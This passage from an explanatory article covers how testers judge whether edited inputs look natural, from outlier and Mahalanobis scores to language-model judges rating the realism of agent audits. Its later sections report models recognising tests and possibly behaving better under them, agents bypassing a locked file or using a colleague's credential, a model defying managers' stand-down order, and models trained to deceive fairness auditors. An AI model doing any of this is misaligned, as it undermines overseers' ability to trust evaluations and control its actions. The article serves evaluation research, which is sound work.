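2. The local reachability density, lrd(x), is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from x to its k nearest neighbours.
3. The factor is the average of lrd(z)/lrd(x) over those neighbours.

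The edited cow is 3 and 3.16 away from its two nearest neighbours, an average of 3.08. Those neighbours are 1 away from their own neighbours, so the cow's factor is 3.08. The truck's reachability distances are both 6, the same as its neighbours', so its factor is 1. The edit-generation method in *ACE* (2025) typically rejects candidates with a factor above 1.5, a rule that would reject the edited cow and keep the truck.

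Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training embeddings:

M(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average embedding of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. If the variance were 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, moving 3 units horizontally from the average would add 1 to the score, while moving 3 units vertically would add 9. In the example, the shared variance is 4.625 in both directions. The edited cow is 0.5 units from the cows' average in one direction and 3.5 in the other, so it scores (0.25 + 12.25)/4.625, or 2.70.

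| Picture | Distance to second-nearest | Local outlier factor | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited cow | 3.16 | 3.08 | 2.70 |
| Unedited truck | 5.10 | 1.00 | 4.32 |

Mahalanobis distance also ranks the pictures in the wrong order, because the trucks vary widely and dominate the shared covariance. The edited cow would score 50 if the distance used the cows' own variance of 0.25.

### Sudden jumps and short embeddings

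The local outlier factor does better in this example, but it has its own weaknesses. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) proposed a one-neighbour version to check whether an edit is plausible. This version divides the distance from the edited input to its nearest training example by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbour. The paper considers only training examples of the predicted class, but one weakness is easier to see without that restriction.

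A picture at (5.5, 0) is 4.5 units from both the nearest cow and the nearest truck. If it moves slightly left, its nearest neighbour is a cow that is 1 unit from the next cow, so the factor is 4.5 / 1 = 4.5. If it moves slightly right, its nearest neighbour is a truck that is 6 units from the next truck, so the factor falls to 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. *DCFO* (2025) warns about such jumps. The factor can also miss unusual inputs. *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2020) found it considerably less sensitive than kernel-based detectors to out-of-distribution edits of time series.

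Mahalanobis distance relies on the assumptions that each class's embeddings follow a Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that many image classifiers violate both. In one network, the lengths of the embeddings varied far more than a Gaussian would allow, and pictures with longer embeddings received higher scores whether or not they were in-distribution.

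Mahalanobis distance sometimes accepts a completely black picture, partly because pictures with little variation in colour often activate a network only weakly, which produces short embeddings. In tests on 17 kinds of artificial picture, three networks accepted more than 10% of the pictures for 5, 10 and 14 kinds respectively. When Müller and Hein divided every embedding by its length before calculating the distance, all three networks passed all 17 tests. They did not test partly masked photographs, but a large grey mask could shorten an embedding in the same way. Masking might then make a picture look more natural when measured by the uncorrected distance, as it can with log-likelihood.

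### Maximum softmax probability and energy

A classifier calculates a number called a logit, f_c(x), for each label c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c(x) = exp f_c(x) / Σ_j exp f_j(x)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and a low value marks an input as unusual. The energy score combines the logits differently, and a high value marks an input as unusual:

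E(x) = −log Σ_j exp f_j(x)

Suppose a picture has logits of 6 for "cow", 2 for "horse" and 1 for "truck". Its maximum softmax probability is 0.976 and its energy is −6.02. A second picture, with logits of 2, −2 and −3, has the same maximum softmax probability because each logit is lower by 4. Its energy is higher, at −2.02, so it is more unusual by the energy score. Softmax probability depends only on the differences between the logits, while energy also depends on how high they are overall.

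Neither score measures whether a picture came from the training distribution. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* proposed maximum softmax probability as a simple detector. The paper reports that a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because most digits scored higher. For a classifier trained on film reviews, it separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95.

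Subtler differences were harder to detect. For a model that had learned grammar from newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blogs, which are closer to newspapers in style. A review with one changed word is even closer to the reviews a model was trained on, so it may be harder still to detect.

Li and colleagues show that these detectors fail in two ways because they treat uncertainty about the label as uncertainty about where the input came from. First, an ordinary input can have an uncertain label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier's output can reasonably be uncertain. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with pictures of objects outside ImageNet's classes, the AUROC was about 0.6.

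Second, a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input. A small network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet were as confident about striped textures as about ordinary photographs, so the detectors did little better than guessing on those textures.

Their language experiment is closer to minimal-edit testing. They used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary sentence pairs. At least 95% of pairs written about image captions also passed. These pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data but come from a different kind of text. The model may well have labelled them correctly, which would justify its confidence, but the threshold failed to detect that the text was different.

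### Information missing from the embedding

Distances between embeddings have a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled 95% of new pictures correctly. They then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs, which were not in the training data. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The training task only required the network to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so it didn't need to learn what separates cats from dogs.

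To estimate how much error such missing information causes, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on embeddings of both in-distribution and OOD pictures. An ordinary detector never has these OOD examples. They tested the oracle on new pictures, using four networks trained on ImageNet and three sources of OOD pictures: objects outside ImageNet's classes, textures, and wildlife. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder OOD pictures from ImageNet photographs. They call the remaining error, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible for any method that uses those embeddings.

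The oracle gives an estimate, not a mathematical limit. If OOD embeddings surrounded the in-distribution ones, no flat boundary could separate the two groups, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. In the comparison across networks of different sizes, the best standard detector was consistently worse than the oracle, so the estimate is reasonable for those cases.

### Choosing the right directions

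An embedding may contain the information needed to detect damaged pictures and still give a poor distance, because Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 independent directions, each with a variance of 1, and damaged pictures differ from ordinary ones by 5 standard deviations in a single direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of ordinary pictures averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The damage raises that average by only 25, which gives an AUROC of about 0.65, whereas a detector that used only the affected direction would be almost perfect.

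Li and colleagues measured this effect with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of embeddings varies most. They applied it to the in-distribution and OOD embeddings together, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, and chose the number that gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a common type of image network, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

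The chosen directions did not transfer to other OOD pictures. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect unfamiliar objects made textures and wildlife considerably harder to detect. A tester could expect the same problem with edits, because the directions that reveal a hard outline around a cow may not reveal a shadow that points the wrong way.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows mathematically that if in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs follow Gaussians with the same covariance, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends only on the distance between their means, measured relative to that covariance. The direction of the difference has no effect, because the detector is fitted only to in-distribution inputs, which contain no information about it.

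Standard detectors often perform only modestly worse than a detector that has learned the direction separating OOD inputs from the training data. Balachandran compared them with a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples, across 19 combinations of models and data. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. When the OOD inputs resembled the training data, its advantage over the best standard detector was typically 0.02 to 0.10, although it reached 0.29 in the hardest case.

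Describing the training embeddings more accurately does not necessarily improve detection. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions equally, the model fitted ImageNet embeddings less well but detected unfamiliar objects better. Dividing by the measured variance gives great weight to directions in which training images hardly differ, and Balachandran found that these directions often carry little useful information.

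### Benchmark results and what they answer

These detectors often work, especially with large networks trained on varied pictures. Such a network has to distinguish many kinds of object, so its embeddings are more likely to contain the features that make a new picture unusual. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five collections of OOD pictures. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary photographs, then measured the share of OOD pictures it also accepted. A lower share is better, and a detector that guessed at random would accept 95%.

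| Score | Average of 44 networks | ResNet-50 | Best network (EVA02-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 72.0% | 27.0% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 95.9% | 22.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 67.8% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 49.5% | 19.7% |
| Mahalanobis, embeddings divided by length | 34.9% | 52.0% | 17.7% |

The choice of network mattered at least as much as the choice of score. The energy score was useless with ResNet-50 but worked fairly well with the best network. Some pictures may have been accepted correctly, because most of these collections contain some in-distribution pictures by mistake. On a collection whose creators had removed such pictures, the lowest rate was 18.4%.

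Li and colleagues agree that larger networks and more varied training generally improve detection. But even for the largest network they tested, which was trained on pictures from the internet, they attributed more than 5% of error to information missing from the embeddings when the OOD pictures showed unfamiliar objects.

They tested several other remedies. Adding an "other" label helped only if the training examples for that label resembled the later outliers. When they used cups and skyscrapers as those examples, the classifier labelled bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on outliers improved detection for most collections but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered pictures. Averaging over many plausible versions of a model became less useful as training data increased, because the versions'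 predictions became more similar.

In the benchmarks, pictures whose embeddings are far from the training embeddings often come from outside the training distribution. This answers the objection in practice for similar pictures, but not for edited inputs, because most benchmark pictures show unfamiliar objects, while a picture of a cow on an edited beach still shows a familiar one. Engineers also try to make classifiers ignore changes that do not affect the label, such as the seams left by editing. If they succeed, the classifier's embeddings will be poor at revealing those seams.

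This is partly reassuring to a tester, because the classifier's output depends only on its penultimate embedding, so a seam that leaves this embedding unchanged cannot have changed the output. But something other than the intended edit may have moved an embedding to an ordinary position. If a hard outline moved the cow in the two-dimensional example from (1, 1) to (13, 3), the picture would be exactly at the trucks' average. Its Mahalanobis distance would be 0 and its local outlier factor 1, and the classifier would label it a truck because of the outline. A good score would show that the embedding is in a familiar region, which makes erratic behaviour less likely, but not that the intended edit caused the new label.

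### Small edits stay near their originals

Edited inputs pass distance tests easily because they start from real inputs. Let x be the original and x′ the edited version. By the triangle inequality,

d_k(x′) ≤ d_k(x) + ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖

Suppose the threshold is 14, the original is 10 from its k-th nearest training example, and the edit moves the embedding by 2. The edited input is then at most 12 from its k-th nearest training example, so it passes regardless of what the edit changed. If the original was a training example, d₁(x′) can't exceed the distance between the original and the edited version, so the tester should at least leave the original out of the comparison.

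Editing a text can move its embedding very little. The film-review classifier in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* averages the vectors of all the words in a review. In a 230-word review, replacing "worst" with "wildest" would move this average by 1/230 of the distance between the two word vectors. A one-word grammatical error would move it by a similarly small amount.

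*Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2021) evaluated edited pictures of handwritten digits using trust scores, which divide an input's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class. One editing method searched for the smallest change that would make a network classify a misclassified picture correctly. The edited pictures had almost the same trust scores as the originals, and people often could not see any difference.

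Such edits tend to be adversarial examples. Another method produced blurry pictures with an average trust score of 0.977, where a score below 1 means the picture is closer to a different class. The score was therefore some indication of visible blurring, but not of the tiny changes most likely to mislead a tester.

Mahalanobis distance can be more sensitive to small changes. If training embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, moving 0.1 from the average in that direction adds 100 to the score. A faint editing trace in such a direction could be easy to detect. This sensitivity can also cause false alarms, because small variances are hard to estimate accurately.

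A tester can also examine the movement e(x′) − e(x) instead of the final position e(x′). Suppose an edit replaces one pasture with another and moves the picture by 2. That may look unremarkable among training examples that are 10 apart, but it is a large movement if such replacements usually move a picture by only 0.5.

An edit that changes the tested model's output must also change that model's embedding, but it may barely change another network's embedding. This is a reason to measure distance using the tested model's embeddings, although doing so creates another problem.

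### Scores taken from the tested model

In the earlier example, replacing a pasture with a beach lowered the probability of "cow" from 0.97 to 0.30. If the other 0.70 is spread over many labels, none above 0.30, the maximum softmax probability is 0.30 and a detector will probably flag the picture. If all 0.70 goes to "camel", the maximum is 0.70 and the same picture may pass. In both cases, the naturalness score is calculated from the output the tester is trying to explain.

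A classifier that relies on pasture should become less confident when the pasture is edited out of a picture. If a tester takes that drop in confidence as a sign that the picture is unnatural and discards it, they lose evidence of the reliance the test was meant to find. Embedding distances have the same problem, since removing the pasture will move the embedding much further in a classifier that relies on pasture than in one that ignores it.

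Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, showed that a correlation in the training data can change these scores. They trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds and varied how often each kind appeared on its usual background. The background gave no information about the bird at 50% but was a useful clue at 90%. They then measured how many OOD pictures passed the energy-score threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution pictures.

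| OOD pictures | Accepted, 50% on usual background | Accepted, 90% on usual background |
|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes without birds | 59.9% | 74.4% |
| Other scenes (iSUN) | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| House numbers | 15.3% | 43.9% |

The increase for land and water scenes is uncertain because results varied by about 12 points between the four training runs, but the increase for the other scenes is much larger than chance would explain. On average, the networks labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds, which supports the idea that they had learned to use the background.

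Mahalanobis distance reduced the problem only for pictures with unrelated backgrounds. With 70% of birds on their usual background, it accepted 0.8% of the pictures with unrelated backgrounds but 69.4% of the land and water scenes. A tester who removed a bird from a lake and checked the edited picture with the tested network could therefore get a good score because the network relied on the lake.

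Balachandran gives an example of how such dependence can produce a false finding. An earlier version of Balachandran's paper reported that labelled examples became more useful as OOD inputs became more similar to the training data, with a correlation of −0.79. But the measure of similarity was itself a detector's score. When Balachandran replaced it with a measure from a separate network, the correlation shrank to −0.035, and Balachandran retracted the finding.

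A separate scorer avoids this direct circularity, but it may have learned the same associations as the tested model. Another network trained on the same photographs of cows in pasture would probably also associate cows with grass. A network trained on more varied pictures is less likely to do so, but its embeddings are a weaker guide to what is unusual for the tested model. A tester can use the tested model's embedding to check whether its internal state is unfamiliar, and the separate network to detect changes in the picture independently of how the tested model responds.

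### Natural-looking edits from manipulated models

Even a score calculated directly from the input data does not show that a test describes the model accurately. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) studied edits called counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to an input that would reverse a model's decision. For someone refused a loan, the change might be a certain increase in income. Auditors can check whether a model treats different groups fairly by comparing the changes each group needs.

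The researchers trained models to deceive such an auditor. The usual search for the smallest change that reverses a decision gave similar results for both groups, so the models looked fair. But when the researchers first added a small, secret change to the data of people in the favoured group, the same search found changes up to 20 times smaller that reversed the decision. In their illustration, first changing a male loan applicant's age by half a year was enough to make the required change much smaller.

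They then checked whether the suggested edits looked unrealistic, using the one-neighbour outlier factor to compare each edited input with real examples that had the favourable outcome. In data about crime in US communities, edits found after the secret change were outliers less often than edits for an unmanipulated model, while edits found without the secret change were outliers slightly more often. Other data and search methods gave a similar pattern. The paper's statement that edits from manipulated models look more in-distribution therefore applies only to edits found after the secret change.

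The outlier factor measures how closely an edited input resembles real examples. A model's owner can still manipulate which edits a search finds by shaping the model's decisions so that the search stops near real examples and misses a much smaller change that would work. An auditor can therefore conclude from a low outlier factor that an edit resembles real cases, but not that the model treats the groups fairly.

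### Scores for sets of edits

A tester who has made many edits can compare the whole set with a set of real inputs. Fréchet distance compares the averages and covariances of their embeddings:

F = ‖μ_R − μ_E‖² + Tr[Σ_R + Σ_E − 2(Σ_R Σ_E)^½]

If each embedding is a single number, the formula becomes (μ_R − μ_E)² + (σ_R − σ_E)², where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation, and R and E stand for the real and edited inputs. If the averages are 0 and 0.3 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, the distance is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

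Fréchet distance depends only on the means and covariances of the two sets of embeddings. Suppose the real embeddings are −1 or 1 with equal probability, while three quarters of the edited ones are 0 and the rest are split equally between −2 and 2. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so their Fréchet distance is 0, although they have no value in common.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this difference. It uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two embeddings are. A Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is

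MMD² = average k within R + average k within E − 2 × average k between R and E

With the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/2), the averages in the example are 0.568, 0.645 and 0.532, which gives an MMD² of about 0.15. With unlimited data and a Gaussian kernel, MMD is 0 only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical. The kernel's width affects how easily a difference can be detected in a limited sample. Neither measure can detect damage that the embeddings don't capture.

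Both measures also depend on which real inputs the edited ones are compared with. If the real images show cows in pasture and the edits put the cows on a beach, the distance will increase even if every edit is flawless. Comparing the edited images with their own originals is too lenient when the edits are small, because the Fréchet distance cannot exceed the average squared distance that the edits move the embeddings.

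The Fréchet distance also depends on the size of the sets. A commonly used network produces embeddings of 2,048 numbers, whose covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. A thousand pictures are far too few to estimate them all accurately, so even two sets of real photographs that size can have a substantial Fréchet distance.

Neither measure can show that a particular input is within the training distribution, because very different sets can have the same score. Suppose a tester has 1,000 edited pictures and each embedding is one number, with a standard deviation of 1 among real inputs. If 990 edits match the real inputs and the other 10 are shifted by 5, the Fréchet distance is about 0.016. It would be the same if all 1,000 edits were shifted by about 0.13. A set with ten badly damaged pictures can therefore have the same score as a set in which every picture may look almost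 perfect. A high score does not show that a particular picture is outside the distribution either, because each edit may be convincing by itself even if the set varies too little.

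## Asking a judge to tell edited inputs from real ones

Fréchet distance and MMD compare two sets of inputs with a fixed formula, and they miss any difference that the embeddings don't capture. A tester can instead mix edited inputs with real ones and ask a judge to tell them apart. If the judge does no better than chance, the edits pass the test for that judge. Strict indistinguishability would require every possible judge to fail, which nobody can test. In practice, the judge is a classifier trained for the task, a person or a language model.

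### Training a classifier to find the edits

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a general way to decide whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. For edited photographs, the steps are:

1. Label the real photographs 0 and an equal number of edited ones 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
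4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

If the two distributions are the same, the accuracy should stay near 50%. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), the accuracy then roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n), where n is the number of test photographs. With 400 test photographs, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% would be fairly strong evidence of a difference. With 50 photographs, it is 7.1 points, so an accuracy of 55% could easily be due to chance.

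The tester should keep each original and its edited copy on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise, a classifier that has memorised an original as "real" may give the edited copy the same label, which makes the edits look harder to detect than they are.

The classifier also provides a score for each photograph. Let C(x) be the probability it gives to "real". *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) explains that if training minimises the usual loss (binary cross-entropy), the best possible classifier is

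C*(x) = p_real(x) / [p_real(x) + p_edit(x)]

If C*(x) is 0.2, the photograph's density among edited pictures is four times its density among real ones. The classifier therefore estimates a likelihood ratio without estimating either density, and the ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The lowest possible loss is log 4 − 2 JSD, where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions. (The paper prints both signs reversed.)

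Accuracy reliably above 50% proves that the edited and real inputs come from different distributions. Since no real classifier is ideal, accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that the distributions match, and the tester may just need a better classifier.

A judge may tell edited inputs from real ones by a difference that doesn't affect the model under test. For example, if the editing software saves files with stronger compression, a classifier could identify every edited picture from the compression alone, even if the compression has no effect on the model. Saving the originals with the same software removes that clue.

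### People as judges

In *Perceptual Models of Machine-Edited Text* (Merkhofer, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021), six native English speakers each compared pairs of sentences and chose the one that seemed more likely to have been altered by a machine. They could see the rest of the abstract or post that the sentences came from. In 2,054 of the comparisons, one sentence was the original. The table gives the share of these in which the judge mistook the original for the altered one. If the edits were undetectable, this share would be 50%.

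| Editing method | Scientific abstracts | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Translating into Portuguese and back | 21% | 10% |
| Replacing one word with a paraphrase | 4% | 3% |
| Rewriting with a variational autoencoder | 8% | 2% |
| Rewriting to fit a chosen sentence structure | 2% | 6% |
| Swapping a few letters for unlikely ones | 1% | 1% |
| Swapping a few characters for similar-looking ones | 0% | 1% |

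Current language models edit far better than these tools, so the percentages are out of date. The one-word replacements are still instructive because people nearly always spotted them when they could compare the two versions, even though the sentences were about 20 words long.

Language-model scores were a poor substitute for the human judges. Two people agreed on about 76% of these choices, while GPT-2's scores for each sentence together with its neighbours matched people's choices on 67%. Merkhofer and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the generated text that best fooled people was easy for software to detect. Human approval is therefore weak evidence that an input is free of traces a model might respond to, and a classifier may flag inputs for traces that affect nobody.

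### When rarity gives the edit away

A judge can also identify edited inputs by the rare combination that the tester created on purpose. Suppose that 0.5% of real cow photographs show a beach and all the edited ones do. Given equal numbers of each, a classifier that labels every beach picture "edited" would be 99.75% accurate, even if the edits were flawless. A more capable judge is more likely to know that cows are seldom on beaches, so improving the judge does not solve this problem.

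As with likelihood scores, the tester can solve this by comparing edited photographs of cows on beaches with real ones. If real ones are too scarce, the tester can ask the judge to pick out edits that only swap one pasture for another. If the judge succeeds, that would suggest the software is damaging the images, although it may edit grass better than sand.

### Realism win rate for language-model agents

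Judges have become important in testing language-model agents, which use tools such as a file editor or an email program to carry out tasks. Outsiders usually can't inspect these models' training data, and even developers would struggle to estimate how likely a 30-turn conversation is. Testers often construct the whole conversation. In the open-source tool Petri, for example, an "auditor" model plays the user and invents the results of tool calls, while the "target" model under test responds. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

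In such an audit, an edit might deliberately introduce something rare, such as an opportunity to sabotage a project, but accidentally introduce a flaw, such as a tool result that looks fake. These flaws also matter because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use the realism win rate to measure how realistic a constructed transcript is. They pair the transcript with each of a set of real ones, tell a language model judge that one of the two is from a test and the other from a real user, and have it rank them by realism. The win rate is the share of pairings in which the judge ranks the constructed transcript as more realistic. If the judge cannot tell the two apart, the expected rate is 50%. A rate of 10% means that the judge identifies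 the test in 90% of pairings.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran Petri audits from 149 written instructions, each describing a behaviour to test. The judge was another copy of the target model. The real transcripts were 20 chats involving misuse or users in unusual or vulnerable situations, taken from the public WildChat collection, and 20 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. The researchers then repeated the audits with a method that revised the auditor's messages to make them more realistic.

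| Target and judge | Win rate before revision | Win rate after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Revision helped with every model, but GPT-5.5 still identified the audit in 94% of pairings. The ideal is 50%, the rate expected from a judge that cannot tell audits from real inputs. In a related experiment, the smaller Haiku 4.5 mistook the audit for the real input in 66% of pairings before revision and 83% after. It was therefore separating the two groups more consistently after revision, but with the labels reversed.

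### Realism against the purpose of the test

Ahlqvist and colleagues also had language models rate how faithfully each audit carried out its instructions, and rescaled the ratings to 0–1. Revision lowered adherence for all four targets, from 0.88 to 0.73 with GPT-5.5 and modestly with the others. More revision made the trade-off steeper. In a smaller experiment on Sonnet 4.6, the heaviest revision raised the win rate from 9% to 34% but lowered adherence from 0.89 to 0.79.

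In one audit, GPT-5.5 played the monitoring system of a power station that was exceeding its emission limits and misreporting its emissions. Managers ordered it to stand down, but it defied them and raised an external alert when a falsified report was about to go to the regulator. In the revised audit, the station stayed within its limits, nobody ordered GPT-5.5 to stand down, and the manager was reachable. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved channel. The revised audit is more believable, but it no longer contains the conflict that the original tested.

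Dropping the test does not explain all of the improvement, because win rates also rose on the audits whose adherence had hardly fallen. The adherence ratings are less certain, because nobody checked them against human ratings.

More realistic tests can also expose behaviour that crude ones miss. In another audit, the target models acted as a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. When the instructions said so openly and the user simply asked for a drug, every model refused. In the revised version, the instructions read like those for ordinary shop software and the user wrote like a regular customer. Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and returned a ranked list, and identified its mistake one turn later. Across all the audits, ratings of concerning behaviour rose for three target models and fell for GPT-5.5.

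### Realistic tasks and realistic environments

A judge may recognise an audit from its task, such as an invitation to sabotage research, or from its environment, such as tool results that look invented. To separate these two cues, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute summarised the tasks in their colleagues' real Claude Code sessions and had a simulator, an improved version of Petri, run the same tasks (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). Any remaining difference between the simulated and real sessions should then come mainly from the environment.

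The models could hardly tell these pairs apart. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When the simulator ran sabotage scenarios, all the models recognised them more often than not, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes. This comparison works like the one with real beach cows. With the task held constant, most of the apparent artificiality disappeared.

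Kissane and colleagues found direct evidence that a judge can rank a transcript as less realistic just because its content is rare. When they paired real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 consistently ranked chats with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A low win rate for an audit about a harmful request can therefore be due partly to its subject and partly to flaws in the simulation.

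The same researchers gave auditors real system prompts (standing instructions to the model), tool definitions and code. These materials raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits about cheating on programming tests, but left it near zero in an audit where the target could prevent its own shutdown. Rewriting the shutdown scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%.

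Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task need not invalidate a test if the same tasks also occur in real use. A model that suspects a test whenever the stakes are high would do so with real users too, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative. This argument is sound, but it does not apply to tasks that models have not yet encountered outside tests.

Near-chance results may also not hold for newer models. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran a similar comparison with such models, starting each simulation from the first message of a real coding session and pairing the result with that session. Even with their best single method, win rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%. The simulators and sessions differed from those in the UK study, so stronger models may not be the only reason for the low rates, but matching the task does not guarantee a convincing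 environment.

### Continuing a real session

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut a real, public Claude Code session partway through and let an auditor write up to three further exchanges that lead to a chosen situation. For example, the target model may need to change a locked file, or may find a colleague's credential after its own stops working. Because much of the original session remains, this is closer to editing an input than a standard audit, which builds the whole session.

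The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared 90 of these audits with 30 other real sessions, a third of which contained misbehaviour so that misbehaviour alone would not reveal an audit. The audits won 42% of pairings, and the 10 real sessions they came from won 43%. That 43% is a better benchmark than 50%, because those 10 sessions may look more or less realistic than the 30 reference sessions. Audits built from scratch won 29%.

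The difference of about one point between audits and source sessions had a 95% confidence interval from −4.0 to +1.5 points, so this judge is unlikely to have found the audits much less realistic. But the judge saw the real beginning together with the constructed ending, and 92% of the variation in win rates was between source sessions. A convincing beginning could outweigh a few odd messages at the end, just as unchanged words pull MiCE's fluency ratio towards 1. A stricter test would show the judge the same beginning with both the real ending and the constructed one.

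The judge may also have been too weak. It ranked audits built from scratch as more realistic in 29% of pairings, compared with 1% to 14% for the stronger models in Ahlqvist and colleagues' study. The two studies used different audits and references, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but the continuations might do worse against a better judge.

These audits still produced misbehaviour. All three targets bypassed the file lock in 87% to 94% of attempts, but they used a colleague's credential in only 1% to 6%, partly because some never came across it. Lim and Neo had told the auditor to observe more than provoke, and they accept fewer useful tests in exchange for realism.

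### Length, format and choice of judge

Judges can also respond to features unrelated to whether a situation is real. Kissane and colleagues asked a judge to pick one audit out of many WildChat conversations. The judge's reasoning mentioned that the audit was much longer than the others, although real conversations can be long too. Lim and Neo checked for this by cutting each audit and its source session to the same length. The win rates were 44% and 45%, so length does not explain their result.

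When Ahlqvist and colleagues changed only whether the system prompt and tool definitions came before or after the conversation, the win rates changed, especially for Opus 4.7. The win rates also changed when they had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 judge each other's coding audits, although revised audits still scored higher than unrevised ones. A tester can therefore compare two versions of an audit under one judge with more confidence than they can interpret a single win rate.

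Such comparisons can still conflict. Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran targets inside real coding software instead of an imitation of it. In one set of tests on Opus 4.7, the judge picked these audits over real sessions in 13.6% of pairings, compared with 15.8% for standard audits. But when the judge compared the two kinds of audit directly, it picked the ones in real software 59.2% of the time. The judge may have relied on different features in different pairings, in which case these percentages don't measure realism on a single scale.

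### Deployment as the reference

The real transcripts in these studies come from deployment, the use of a model by real people after its release, and not from its training data. Developers also train agents on simulated tasks, so a constructed transcript might resemble a model's training data more closely than a real user's session does. A win rate of 50% would show that the audit looks like real use to the judge, but not that it lies within the training distribution.

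Deployment is the better reference for many audits because the tester wants to predict what the model will do with real users, but it is worse for finding out whether a strange response reflects something the model learned.

The samples of deployment transcripts are also small and narrow. Kissane and colleagues used sets of 25 to 30 transcripts, one of which came entirely from the first author's coding. Ahlqvist and colleagues used coding sessions from four research fellows at one organisation. A judge could pick such transcripts as real over an audit set in a hospital or a bank because the audit set's subject is unfamiliar, even if it would pick them over real hospital and bank sessions just as often.

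### Noticing a test without being asked

A judge is told that exactly one of two transcripts is a test and can compare them, whereas the target sees only one conversation and has no reason to expect a test. Researchers therefore also check whether targets mention, without prompting, that they might be in a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat this measure as a lower bound on awareness, since a model can suspect a test without saying so. They consider the ability to pick out tests when asked probably closer to an upper bound.

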